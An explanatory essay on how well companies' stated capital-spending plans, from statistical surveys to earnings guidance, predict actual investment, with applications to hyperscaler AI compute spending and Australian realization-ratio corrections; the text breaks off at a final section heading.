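# Do companies' stated investment plans predict what they spend on AI and computing?

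## Stated plans, actual spending and how the two are compared

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on assets it will use for years, such as buildings, machines, servers and chips. Firms usually decide on this spending well before they pay for it, and many disclose the amount early to government statisticians, shareholders, the press or a supplier. Any such advance disclosure is a stated plan. Germany's ifo Institute, an economic research body, began surveying manufacturers about their plans in the 1950s. According to Sauer and Wollmershäuser's *The ifo Investment Expectations*, such surveys are useful because investment moves closely with the business cycle, but official figures on it arrive only after a considerable delay.

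AI forecasters now use stated plans too, because the most capable AI models need enormous computing capacity, or compute, and the few companies that buy most of it say in advance roughly what they will spend. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. From their model and the steady trends of 2019 to 2025, they derived that the growth rate of this length is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so halving compute growth would halve growth in task length. They then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model predicted that agents would reach month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend simply continued. The 2033 date therefore depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's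 projection. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, also uses investment to project how many very large models developers will release by 2030.

### Capex, compute spending and who does most of it

In a company's accounts, capex appears in the cash-flow statement as purchases of property and equipment. The company pays for an asset when it buys it, but charges the cost against profit in yearly portions over the asset's life, which accountants call depreciation. Executives at Alphabet, Google's parent company, quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), said that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of around six years, and the rest went to data centers, which last from seven to forty years.

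Compute spending is what a company pays for computing capacity, however it obtains it, and only partly overlaps with capex. Amazon's capex of $78.7 billion in that same quarter included $51.1 billion for its cloud business, and the remainder went to the rest of the company, including warehouses. Some compute spending also falls outside capex. When a large technology company buys computing services from a specialist data-center owner such as CoreWeave, it records the payments as an operating expense rather than capex (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). Long leases can be recorded either way.

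Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending. They are the main hyperscalers, firms that run very large cloud data centers. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, based on how many simple operations it can perform per second, and it misses some owners. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capex at $381 billion in 2025. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts 2026 capex at as much as $828 billion, but it counts SpaceX (which includes the AI company xAI) in place of Oracle. The 2026 total adds up the companies' stated plans, using the top of the range wherever a company gave one.

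### Four kinds of stated plan

Some stated plans are answers to questionnaires from statistics offices or research institutes, whose results are read by economists and governments. The Australian Bureau of Statistics asks thousands of businesses how many dollars they expect to spend. The ifo Institute used to ask manufacturers for amounts too, but since 2015 it has asked only whether investment will be higher than, about the same as or lower than the year before. A wrong answer has no consequences for the respondent, since the statisticians publish totals by industry and investors don't see individual firms' replies. Respondents therefore have no one to impress, but they also have little reason to be careful. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Predicting Private New Capital Expenditure Using Expectations Data* (1994), nearly two-thirds of businesses with fewer than 141 employees gave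 a rounded figure for expected investment, compared with just over a third for money they had already spent.

Guidance is a listed company's public forecast of its own results or spending, usually given every quarter. Meta, the owner of Facebook, began 2026 expecting capital expenditure of $115–135 billion for the year. It gave a range of $130–145 billion with its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026) and revised this to $135–145 billion in October, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

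Companies protect themselves against being held to these numbers. At the start of Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), an executive warned that results "may differ materially" and that the company had no obligation to update its forecasts. The pressure on companies comes from investors. Newsday reported that Meta's share price fell in October 2025, when shareholders seemed uneasy about its spending on AI. A year later the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value in one day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes partly to the new spending totals and partly to a weak outlook from the chipmaker Intel. In both cases investors reacted to the size of the planned spending long before anyone could check the plans' accuracy. Finance chiefs therefore have some reason to start low and revise upwards, though it is hard to prove that this is their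 motive.

Some "company figures" are compiled by analysts. Microsoft gives no annual capex guidance in its filings with the US securities regulator, so Wachter and Wachter took its 2026 figure from analysts' compilations of quarterly disclosures and remarks on earnings calls. A consensus forecast, the average of analysts' published forecasts, is even further from a stated plan. Vanguard, the investment company, charts hyperscaler capex to 2030 using consensus forecasts for the later years, and the chart's description lists 2026 under actual spending, although the year is not over.

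A project announcement gives a place, a size and a total cost. The company and its partners are addressing local officials, customers, investors and rivals. If the project shrinks or is delayed, they usually suffer little more than some embarrassment and perhaps lost deposits. The announced total is also hard to match to one company's capital spending in a given year. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of Meta's data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas at $41 billion, but Meta has committed to put up only 20% of it, about $8 billion, and will then pay rent on the buildings from 2028 and 2029. *Realisation Ratios in the Capital Expenditure Survey* (2013), by economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes the same difficulty with databases of big projects, which list each project's value but not when the money will be spent, and cover only some of the projects underway.

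A signed contract is a promise to a supplier, landlord or power company, and the public learns of it mostly through totals in financial reports. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses what it ordered, so the plan binds as long as the buyer can pay. Contracts don't give a clear date for the spending. Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times the top of its capex guidance for the year, but those agreements run over many years and include inventory and energy as well as data-center equipment. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with starting dates spread over its fiscal years 2026 to 2031.

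### The realization ratio

The standard way to compare a plan with its outcome is to divide one by the other:

R = actual spending / planned spending

The realization ratio is a firm's actual spending divided by its planned spending. A firm that plans to spend 100 and spends 120 has a ratio of 1.2. If it spends only 80, the ratio is 0.8. When a company gives a range for its planned spending, the denominator is usually the midpoint.

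The ratio means little without the horizon, the time between the statement and the end of the period it covers. Suppose Meta ends 2026 having spent $140 billion, the middle of its October range. R is 1.12 against the midpoint of its January guidance, $125 billion, but about 1.02 against the midpoint of its July guidance, $137.5 billion. Whether Meta "met its guidance" or "overshot it" therefore depends on which guidance is used.

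The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *The Application of Realisation Ratios to the Survey of New Capital Expenditure* (2009) explains that realisation ratios move towards 1 as the forecast horizon shortens. This is partly because a late estimate for the year includes money the firm has already spent. Meta, for example, had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September 2026, so its October guidance was a forecast of only the remaining $49–59 billion. A $5 billion miss would be under 4% of the full-year total but about 9% of the fourth-quarter spending that Meta was forecasting.

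A ratio of actual to planned spending far from 1 does not prove that a company planned badly. *The Relationship Between Actual Investment and Survey-Based Expectations* (1988), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, attributes much of the gap between Australian firms' plans and their spending to surprises in short-term interest rates and the business cycle.

Forecasters mostly use the root mean square error to summarize many years of misses in one number. They square each error, average the squares and take the square root. Squaring stops overshoots and undershoots from cancelling out, and it makes large misses count for more. Errors of 10%, −10% and 30% have an average size of 16.7% but a root mean square error of 19.1%. The Reserve Bank economists measured each error as the difference between the natural logarithms of forecast and outcome, since investment tends to grow exponentially. On that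 scale, spending 1.2 times the plan is as large an error as spending the plan divided by 1.2.

### Three separate questions about accuracy

People who ask whether plans "predict" spending may mean whether plans are unbiased, whether they get the direction of change right, or whether they improve on a forecast that ignores them. Plans can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

Plans are unbiased if R averages about 1 over many years. People tend to check for this, but bias matters less than it seems to, because forecasters can correct for it if it is steady. If a firm always spent 1.3 times its plan, anyone who knew this could forecast its spending perfectly by multiplying the plan by 1.3. Plans would be nearly useless for forecasting if R swung between 0.5 and 1.5, even if it averaged 1. It takes a long record to establish that a bias is steady. Australian statisticians have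 decades of surveys covering thousands of businesses. For the AI boom, there are a handful of companies and about three years of data, because their combined capex began its steep climb only in 2024.

A looser test is whether spending rises when firms say it will. The ifo questions suit this test well. The institute subtracts the percentage of firms answering "lower" from the percentage answering "higher" and compares this balance with the later change in private investment. Sauer and Wollmershäuser report a correlation of 0.78 for the spring survey and 0.85 for the autumn one, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. These correlations are strong, but they don't measure whether the amounts match. Plans that always indicated half the true change would still have a correlation of 1. For AI spending, the direction test is now almost too easy to be informative, because capex has risen steeply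 each year since 2023 and the largest spenders already say it will rise again in 2027.

The most demanding test compares plans with a naive benchmark, a forecast that ignores them, such as one based on last year's growth rate or the long-run average. These benchmarks can differ widely. Wachter and Wachter's figures show the five hyperscalers' capex growing 69% in 2025. Repeating that growth would bring 2026 capex to about $640 billion, while growth at the average rate since 2022, about 35% a year, would bring it to about $515 billion. Guidance may look less impressive against the higher forecast, so a fair tester picks the benchmark before seeing the result.

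The test also has to be out-of-sample, meaning that each forecast uses only what was known at the time. A forecast for 2005 uses data up to 2004, a forecast for 2006 uses data up to 2005, and so on. Otherwise, a method with enough adjustable parts can fit the past closely and still fail on the next year. *Realisation Ratios in the Capital Expenditure Survey* uses this approach and makes its first forecast from the survey only after 11 years of data. Its benchmark, the historical average growth of investment, leaves out the latest year because a forecaster would not yet have had that number at the time of the early survey estimates.

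The economists first corrected firms' plans for the usual bias. In mining, the corrected plans then beat the benchmark. Outside mining, the first three estimates for each year, which contain no actual spending, did no better than the historical average. Even so, the mining forecasts had much larger errors than the non-mining forecasts. The economists suggested that a mining boom had made past growth a poor guide, which would make the benchmark easier to beat for any plan that reflected the boom at all. AI spending in 2026 looks similar, in that companies' guidance may well be more accurate than extrapolation and still miss by tens of billions of dollars.

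## Testing whether survey plans forecast better than simple extrapolation

The Australian test covers a single survey, in which firms' plans forecast better than the historical average in mining but not outside mining. Economists have run similar tests in the United States, Britain, South Africa and Italy. The results vary, partly because some surveys ask firms for amounts and others ask only whether spending will rise, stay the same or fall.

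### Turning answers into a forecast

Forecasting from planned spending amounts takes little more than addition. If a representative sample of firms spent $100 billion last year and plans to spend $110 billion this year, the forecast is growth of 10%, which the forecaster can then correct for the plans' usual bias. Respondents have the harder task, because they need a budget or at least a considered guess to give an amount.

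Up-or-down answers are easier to give and harder to use. Forecasters usually start from the same balance that the ifo Institute uses. If 50% of firms expect to invest more and 20% expect to invest less, it is 30. This isn't a growth rate, so the forecaster looks at how much growth went with each level of the balance in the past and fits a straight line:

growth = a + b × balance

Suppose the past record gives a = −1 and b = 0.2. A balance of 30 then becomes a forecast of 5% growth.

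The balance doesn't measure the size of each firm's change, so a firm planning to spend 2% more can count as much as one planning to double its spending. This does less harm than one might expect in a large survey. *Enhancing survey‐based investment forecasts* (Driver and Meade, 2018) reports that, for part of a South African survey of about 1,200 manufacturing units, separate counts of "up" and "down" explained official investment growth no better than the balance did. For the five hyperscalers, a balance would be nearly worthless because it would be 100 in any year when all five raised their capex, whether the total grew by 10% or by 69%, as it did in 2025.

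Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Jens Larsen and Rain Newton-Smith's *Using surveys of investment intentions* (Bank of England, 2001) uses two British surveys. The Confederation of British Industry, an employers' group, asked manufacturers whether they expected to authorize more or less capital spending in the next twelve months than in the past twelve. The British Chambers of Commerce asked firms how they had changed their investment plans over the past three months. A firm that had planned a deep cut and now plans a smaller one could truthfully answer "less" to the Confederation and "revised upwards" to the Chambers.

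The ifo Institute switched from asking manufacturers for investment amounts to asking whether investment was higher, lower or unchanged. Directions can't be converted back into amounts, so its economists Sauer and Wollmershäuser converted the old amounts into directions to compare them with the new answers. They counted a manufacturer's investment as unchanged if the amounts for two consecutive years were within 1% of each other, and otherwise as higher or lower.

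### American plans in dollars

The US government began collecting firms' investment plans in dollars after the Second World War. Friend and Bronfenbrenner (1955) report in *Plant and Equipment Programs and their Realization* that early each quarter, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission asked a sample of firms what they had spent on plant and equipment in the previous quarter and what they planned to spend in the current quarter and the next. Early each year, firms also gave a plan for the whole year.

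*The Structure and Realization of Business Investment Anticipations* (Foss and Natrella, 1960) compares these annual plans with what firms spent from 1947 to 1957. Total spending came within 3% of the plans in seven of the eleven years. The plans correctly predicted whether spending would rise or fall in every year except 1950, when firms planned to cut spending by 11% but raised it by 2%. Foss and Natrella think the Korean War, which began that summer, explains most of the error in manufacturing, though not necessarily in other industries.

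Their annual figures also allow a comparison with simple extrapolation. From 1948 to 1957, the plans missed the growth rate of total spending by 3.7 percentage points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 10 points, and one that repeated the previous year's growth by 15. Over the full eleven years, planned growth accounts for about 70% of the variation in actual growth. The plans clearly contained real information, but extrapolation was also easy to beat in that decade because growth varied so much from year to year. Investment rose 24% in 1951 and 3% in 1952, then fell 5% in 1954. Extrapolation should do better when spending rises steeply year after year, as hyperscaler capex has since 2023.

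Individual firms often missed their plans by a lot even when the totals were accurate. In 1956, manufacturers as a group came within 1% of their plans because overshoots and undershoots largely cancelled out, but only 30% of them came within 20% of their own figure. Large firms kept closer to their plans than small ones. In a typical year, 48% of manufacturers with assets of at least $50 million came within 20% of plan, compared with 22% of those with less than $10 million. AI spending forecasts cover a few very large companies, so forecasters can expect smaller errors from each company but much less cancelling out. The hyperscalers also share many suppliers and face much the same demand, so their errors probably tend to go in the same direction.

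Manufacturers that planned to spend at least 10% of the value of their existing fixed assets also came closer to their plans than those with smaller programs. Foss and Natrella suggest that this is because large programs include more new buildings, which take a long time to build and require commitments far in advance. Yet large firms with large programs almost always spent less than planned. Part of this pattern is an artefact, since a firm that set its plan too high by mistake would both appear to have a large program and spend less than planned.

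Richard Kopcke, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, evaluated the same survey in 1993. By then the Census Bureau was running it, and about 9,300 companies were answering the annual questions. From 1980 to 1991, the plans differed from the respondents' actual spending by about 2.5% on average. The largest error was 8.8%, in the recession year of 1982. Five types of statistical model, which forecast total business investment from variables such as output and profits, were off by more than 6% on average.

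The plans were a much weaker guide to total investment. Kopcke tested this by giving each model three sets of inputs: its usual variables alone, those variables plus the survey, and those variables plus the previous period's actual investment. If firms' plans contained new information about the future, the models with the survey should have beaten those with past investment, but mostly they didn't. One quarter ahead, a model that used companies' cash flow missed equipment investment by $19.2 billion on average, in 1987 dollars. Adding the survey cut the error to $9.8 billion, while adding the previous quarter's investment instead cut it to $5.4 billion. One year ahead, the three errors were $20.4 billion, $13.6 billion and $12.7 billion. Also one year ahead, adding the survey to a model that already used past investment and output only cut its error from $14.6 billion to $14.3 billion. The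 survey seems to have helped these models largely by showing how much firms were already spending.

Even accurate plans from respondents could forecast economy-wide investment poorly, because respondents' share of that investment changed. Their capital spending was between 77% and 85% of investment in the national accounts from 1960 to 1980, but had risen to 96% by 1991. A forecaster who scaled up the plans by the old ratio would have predicted far too much investment.

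AI forecasters can run into the same problem when they estimate the whole industry's computing capacity from the hyperscalers' plans. That estimate requires a stable ratio between the two, but the five companies' share of the world's AI compute has been rising. Estimating Meta's capex next year avoids this problem because it requires only the respondent's own spending, which plans forecast well in both American periods.

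### How far ahead plans help

Recent spending usually predicts the next quarter's spending better than plans do. Kopcke's tests gave this result for the United States, and the British and South African tests are consistent with it. Plans do better relative to extrapolation over longer periods, though how much better is uncertain.

Larsen and Newton-Smith forecast British business investment by combining the employers' survey for manufacturers' machinery, the Chambers' survey for machinery in services, and new construction orders for buildings. They compared this forecast's errors with those of the investment equation in the Bank of England's model of the economy, which uses output and the cost of capital. For 1991 to 2000, the Bank's equation was more accurate one quarter ahead, with a root mean square error of 2.29% against 3.57% for the survey forecast. Four quarters ahead, the survey forecast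 was more accurate, at 4.03% against 4.46%.

The survey forecast was more accurate than the Bank's equation at four quarters, which is encouraging because the comparison favored the equation. Larsen and Newton-Smith gave it the actual later values of output and the cost of capital, which no real forecaster would have had. But the gap is small, and if the two methods were equally accurate, there would be a 68% chance of seeing a difference like this. The survey forecast also used construction orders, which are contracts that builders have already signed, so the gain didn't come from stated intentions alone. A weighted mix of both forecasts had an error of 4.06%, better than the Bank's equation but no better than the survey forecast alone.

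Driver and Meade ran a more detailed test in South Africa, using a quarterly survey by the Bureau for Economic Research at Stellenbosch University in which manufacturers compared their investment with a year earlier. The benchmark was an autoregression, a formula that forecasts growth from its values in the previous eight quarters. They forecast annual growth in manufacturing investment from 2003 to 2015 and re-estimated every formula each quarter. The errors below, in percentage points, are for forecasts that could have been made early in a quarter from the survey answers and official data available then.

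| Quarters ahead | Survey answers alone | Past growth alone | Past growth and survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 15.5 | 16.9 | 16.2 |

Combining the survey with past growth helps most for the next two quarters, when it clearly beats the survey alone. Its lead over past growth alone is small enough that it could be luck. From three quarters on, the survey beats past growth, but this is weaker evidence of firms' foresight than it looks, because the survey question covers only the next quarter. For later quarters, Driver and Meade had to forecast the survey answers themselves, and such forecasts drift towards the average answer. At eight quarters, the "survey" forecast is probably close to a long-run average, which can beat an autoregression on past growth without any help from firms'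 plans.

Both methods forecast poorly during the financial crisis, and manufacturers' plans gave no better warning of the collapse than the autoregression did. The survey forecast's one-quarter error was 6.8 points before 2009, 23.9 points from 2009 to 2011 and 6.5 points afterwards. The autoregression's error rose from 4.7 to 22.3 points, then fell to 4.2. Errors tended to be larger when official growth had recently switched between positive and negative. This and a few similar signals explained about half of the variation in the size of the errors for current-quarter forecasts, but less than a fifth for next-quarter forecasts.

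Companies' investment plans can switch from growth to decline within a year. According to Maqui (2020), in *Business outlook surveys as indicators of euro area real business investment*, manufacturers in the European Commission's survey expected their 2019 investment to grow by 4% when asked in April, but by November they expected it to fall by 2%. A survey by the data company IHS Markit, which reports the share of firms expecting an increase minus the share expecting a decrease, also turned negative for manufacturing in October 2019, for the first time since 2012. Both surveys pointed to a decline, but only the Commission's indicated its size.

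### Questions about investment and questions about business

Firms' answers to general questions about their business sometimes forecast investment better than their answers about investment itself. Driver and Meade tested how well several survey questions forecast whether investment would rise or fall. They scored each method by taking the share of falls it forecast correctly and subtracting the share of rises it wrongly forecast as falls, so a perfect method scores 1 and a coin toss scores about 0. Manufacturers' answers about how much they would invest in machinery in a year's time compared with now scored 0.18, which is not reliably better than chance. Their answers about general business conditions in a year's time scored 0.58, and the autoregression scored 0.38.

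Driver and Meade suggest that the machinery question did badly because the official figures also include construction. Another possible explanation is that firms know more about their customers and markets than about budgets they haven't yet set.

Österholm (2013), in *Forecasting Business Investment in the Short Term Using Survey Data*, used Swedish firms' answers to general questions about output, orders, prices and jobs to forecast quarterly growth in business investment, testing 77 separate formulas. The 35 forecasts covered 2004 to 2012, and each used investment figures as officially published at the time. This is stricter than the South African test, whose autoregression used figures that included later revisions.

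Whether the survey formulas forecast better depends heavily on the benchmark. Nearly all of them beat a simple autoregression, which had an error of 3.03 percentage points. But only 16 of the 77 beat another formula without survey data, which used only its own error from three quarters earlier and had an error of 2.76 points. The best survey formula used the prices that makers of investment goods expected to charge over the next three months, and had an error of 2.61 points. With 77 formulas tested, some would have done well by luck.

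Averaging all the formulas except the simple autoregression is a fairer test, because the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance which formula will forecast best. This average had an error of 2.66 points, about 4% lower than the stronger benchmark's. Österholm also averaged the ten best formulas, which gave an error of 2.53 points, but he could identify those ten only after seeing the outcomes.

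Italian evidence also favors general questions, at least as an addition to other data. *Forecasting corporate capital accumulation in Italy* (Giordano, Marinucci and Silvestrini, 2021) added firms' answers about business confidence, uncertain demand and difficulty in raising money to a model of company investment. The model generally beat an autoregression, including in test periods chosen to allow for the financial crisis and the later debt crisis. In New Zealand, *Down to business* (Fitchett and Robinson) found that expected profitability and reported trading activity forecast growth in GDP and employment well, but none of the survey's measures reliably improved inflation forecasts.

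Another approach is to match each firm's investment plan to what it later spent. D'Aurizio and Iezzi did this in *Investment forecasting with business survey data* (2011), using two yearly surveys of the same Italian manufacturers. They estimated how spending follows from plans, and their one-year-ahead forecast tracked total investment with limited bias, though errors in any given year could still be large. Matching should help whenever some firms' plans are consistently more reliable than others'. In Foss and Natrella's data, for example, more than three-fifths of small firms spent more than planned, while large firms tended slightly to spend less. A balance for the whole economy can't separate the two groups.

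### Sectors and conflicting results

In Germany, manufacturers' survey answers track investment better than other firms' answers do. Sauer and Wollmershäuser found that the March survey's correlation with actual investment growth was 0.77 in manufacturing, 0.67 in services and 0.62 in trade. By November, when most of the year's spending has already happened, the correlation had risen to 0.83 in manufacturing but had barely changed in services. American manufacturers also did well, whereas railroads missed their plans by more than any other major industry in Foss and Natrella's data.

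Investment in buildings is harder to forecast than investment in equipment. In Kopcke's tests, the models missed building investment badly from the late 1970s on. Adding firms' plans often reduced the errors, but they remained very large. At one year ahead, though, adding the survey to a formula that used only past investment raised its average error from $13.2 billion to $18 billion. Forecasts that included the survey often caught turning points in building investment better, though Kopcke notes that the survey was also more up to date than the models' other inputs.

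The studies found that plans erred in different directions. In the years Foss and Natrella studied, American firms spent more than planned somewhat more often than they spent less. In the years Kopcke studied, firms spent less than planned in nine out of twelve, although the Census Bureau normally adjusts its estimates of planned spending for systematic bias. A forecaster who corrected for the bias seen in the 1950s would have forecast spending in the 1980s less accurately.

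The findings on firm size also differ. Large American firms planned more accurately than small ones, but in the euro area large industrial firms accounted for the downward revision of plans in 2019. Both can be true, because a modest percentage change by a very large firm can move the total more than a large percentage error by a small one.

It is hardest to tell whether plans improve forecasts a year ahead. Kopcke found little gain over other economic data, the British gain may be chance, and part of the South African gain probably comes from the drift towards an average. The strongest year-ahead result is also the oldest, from American firms that gave dollar amounts for their own spending in the 1940s and 1950s. Even that result is an average that includes a large miss in 1950, when the plans were 13 points too low.

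## Correcting a stated plan for its usual error

The usual error can change from one decade to another, as it did in the American surveys, so forecasters need a long and current record. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) has one because it keeps asking firms about a given year's investment, every quarter, until that year is over. Its survey covers around 60% of the country's business investment, according to the financial exchange operator CME Group (2025).

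The correction itself is a single multiplication:

corrected forecast = stated plan × expected realization ratio

The hard part is choosing the expected ratio, because nobody knows the true one until the year has ended.

### Six estimates of one year

Australia's financial year runs from July to June. Firms first estimate their capital spending five or six months before the year starts, then update the estimate five times. From the fourth estimate on, the ABS replaces expected spending with actual spending for the months that have passed, so the seventh figure is actual spending for the full year (*Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia*, 2024).

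For 2025-26, the estimates rose every time:

| Estimate | When firms answered | Months of actual spending included | Amount (A$ billion) | Realization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January–February 2025 | 0 | 148.0 | 1.42 |
| 2 | April–May 2025 | 0 | 155.9 | 1.35 |
| 3 | July–August 2025 | 0 | 174.8 | 1.20 |
| 4 | October–November 2025 | 3 | 191.3 | 1.10 |
| 5 | January–February 2026 | 6 | 199.3 | 1.05 |
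| 6 | April–May 2026 | 9 | 207.6 | 1.01 |
| Outcome | July–August 2026 | 12 | 210.0 | 1.00 |

Financial news services reproduced these ABS figures. Metals Mine published the first estimate in *Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia, December 2024* and the second and third in later summaries. CME Group reported the fourth and sixth estimates, investingLive reported the fifth in *Australia Q4 capex beats expectations as renewable investment lifts outlook* (2026), and Newsquawk reported the outcome.

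The ratio for the third estimate is 210.0 / 174.8 = 1.20, so firms spent 20% more than they had planned at the start of the year.

### Ratios by asset and industry

A ratio for total spending hides large differences between kinds of investment. CEIC's *Australia Private New Capital Expenditure*, a commercial copy of the ABS's data, gives the median ratio for each kind. The medians cover the late 1980s to 2023-24 or 2024-25, except those for all spending, which end in 2019-20.

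| | Estimate 1 | Estimate 3 | Estimate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mining equipment | 1.51 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| Non-mining buildings | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Mining equipment | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Mining buildings | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All spending | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.01 |

Firms' first estimates are too low for every category of spending. By the start of the year, they are typically slightly too high for mining and buildings, but still far too low for equipment outside mining.

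Two studies by economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia measured that last bias. Cassidy, Doherty and Gill's *Forecasting Business Investment Using the Capital Expenditure Survey* (2012) found that spending on non-mining equipment was on average nearly 50% higher than the first estimate. Berkelmans and Spence's *Realisation Ratios in the Capital Expenditure Survey* put it at 30–40% above the early estimates. The bias has been larger lately, with the ratio of actual spending to the first estimate reaching a record 1.90 in 2021-22 and still at 1.75 in 2023-24.

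Much of the bias comes from firms that enter zero. Derek Burnell of the Australian Bureau of Statistics examined individual firms' answers from 1987 to 1991 and found that about 80% of answers from the smallest businesses were zero, compared with about 20% from the largest. Firms also entered zero more often for future spending than for past spending. When a small shop expects to buy nothing and then replaces a broken machine, it raises the ratio of actual to planned spending for the whole economy.

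Large firms that did give a figure erred in the opposite direction. Burnell looked at businesses with at least 276 employees that reported both a planned and an actual amount above zero. They spent less than planned in all eight half-years he studied, with ratios of actual to planned spending between 0.77 and 0.99. He suggests that large firms may report the maximum they have budgeted, to allow for rising prices or other surprises.

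An Australian ratio doesn't apply to a hyperscaler. It partly corrects for small firms that leave out their future purchases, and a hyperscaler's guidance is never zero. The same method works for hyperscalers, but the ratio has to come from their own record of guidance and spending.

Correcting parts of the total separately doesn't always help, even when the parts have very different biases. The third estimate for 2024-25 was A$170.7 billion, and firms spent A$188.8 billion. Multiplying the total by its median ratio of 1.08 gives A$184.4 billion. Correcting mining and non-mining separately gives a total of A$184.5 billion. Correcting buildings and equipment separately, with medians of 0.94 and 1.18, gives only A$176.9 billion. Berkelmans and Spence also found very little difference between forecasting the mining and non-mining totals directly and adding up forecasts of their parts.

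### Five ways to choose the expected ratio

The choice of ratio can change the direction of a forecast. In late 1993, the fourth estimate of investment for 1993-94 was A$25.6 billion, and firms had spent A$25.8 billion in 1992-93. Burnell multiplied the estimate by the previous year's ratio, 1.01, which implied that investment would grow by 0.3%. He also used the average ratio of the past five years, 0.99, which implied a fall of 1.8%.

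Berkelmans and Spence compared five methods:

- **Long-run average:** the average of all past ratios.
- **Five-year average:** the average of the latest five.
- **Last year's ratio:** the latest one alone.
- **Autoregression:** expected ratio = a + b × last year's ratio, with a and b estimated from past data.
- **Autoregression with business conditions:** the same formula plus a term for current business conditions, as measured by National Australia Bank's quarterly survey of firms.

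Correcting this year's plan with last year's ratio gives a forecast of this year's plan × (last year's outcome / last year's plan). Dividing the forecast by last year's outcome gives forecast growth, which equals this year's plan / last year's plan. A forecaster who uses last year's ratio therefore assumes that spending will grow as much as plans did between corresponding estimates, such as the fourth for last year and the fourth for this year.

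The autoregression gives the long-run average when b is 0 and last year's ratio when b is 1 and a is 0. When b is between 0 and 1, the expected ratio falls between the two. For example, if the average is 1.10, last year's ratio was 1.20, and half of an unusual year's deviation tends to persist, then b is 0.5 and the expected ratio is 1.15.

Firms give their first and second estimates before the previous year has ended, so that year's ratio isn't yet known. Burnell forecast that year's outcome from its fifth estimate and used the forecast in place of the actual outcome.

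### Why the long-run average did best

Three studies of the same survey favored three different methods. Burnell used data from 1982 to 1994 to compare only two methods, last year's ratio and the five-year average, and generally preferred last year's. For the first estimate of total investment, last year's ratio had a root mean square error of 15.6%, compared with 19.7% for the five-year average. In mining, the five-year average often did better because spending was so volatile.

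Cassidy and colleagues preferred the autoregression with business conditions, which was generally more accurate than last year's ratio, the five-year average or a forecast of long-run average growth. It should have an advantage because ratios tend to persist somewhat from year to year and to rise when business is good. A year later, Berkelmans and Spence found that the long-run average ratio was generally the most accurate for equipment and buildings, in mining and outside it, and for most of the six estimates.

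The results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2012 comparison didn't include the long-run average ratio. Berkelmans and Spence also tested every method out-of-sample, and they suspect that the more complicated ones overfit, fitting chance variation in the past data. Their earliest forecasts used only 11 annual ratios, which is very little data for estimating two or three numbers instead of the one that the long-run average needs.

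Their other explanation is that firms already take current business conditions into account when they answer in August. If the economy weakens in November, they cut spending, and the year ends with both a low ratio and poor conditions. The two are correlated, but a forecaster in August could not have known November's conditions.

I don't think the ranking is settled, because the test covers only about fifteen years of forecasts. A long-run average is the best choice if ratios vary randomly around a fixed level, but it will be too low for years if that level has risen, as recent ratios for non-mining equipment suggest it may have.

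### Turning points

A five-year average goes wrong when spending changes direction. In a 2009 article, the Australian Bureau of Statistics explained that the average estimates the ratio as it was about two and a half years earlier. The table shows this effect in the recession of the early 1990s, using Burnell's ratios for the third estimate and what each method would have given at the time.

| Year ending June | Actual ratio | Last year's ratio | Five-year average | Average since 1982 |
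|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| 1990 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 1991 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 1992 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| 1993 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.11 |

In 1990 and 1991, the five-year average would have overpredicted investment by almost a quarter. Forecasts using the previous year's ratio adjusted sooner, but they were still 15% too high in 1990 and then too low in the recovery. The average since 1982 did badly throughout, so its later success didn't come from predicting turning points well. In 1990 it was also based on only eight years of data.

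Correcting earlier estimates is riskier still. Burnell corrected the first estimate for 1989-90 with the latest ratio and got about A$39.2 billion, but firms spent A$30.1 billion.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) had trouble with this kind of correction after the 2008 financial crisis. It had been publishing an experimental projection of capital spending, which adjusted companies' plans using the average ratio of actual to planned spending over the previous five years. In 2009 that average still included three years of unusually high ratios from the mining boom, so the projection showed continued growth in building investment. The ABS stopped publishing the projection and instead published the full history of ratios, so that users could choose which to apply. It still considered a five-year average reliable in periods of moderate growth.

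In November 2023, the Australian bank BankSA (2023) used five-year average ratios of actual to planned spending to project investment of A$180.0 billion for 2023-24. Actual investment was A$182.0 billion. The projection was A$0.5 billion too high for non-mining investment and A$2.6 billion too low for mining.

AI spending has grown rapidly since 2023. If hyperscalers spend more than their guidance for a few years and demand then weakens, a correction based on the average error in those years will be most misleading when the forecast matters most.

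### How large the errors remain

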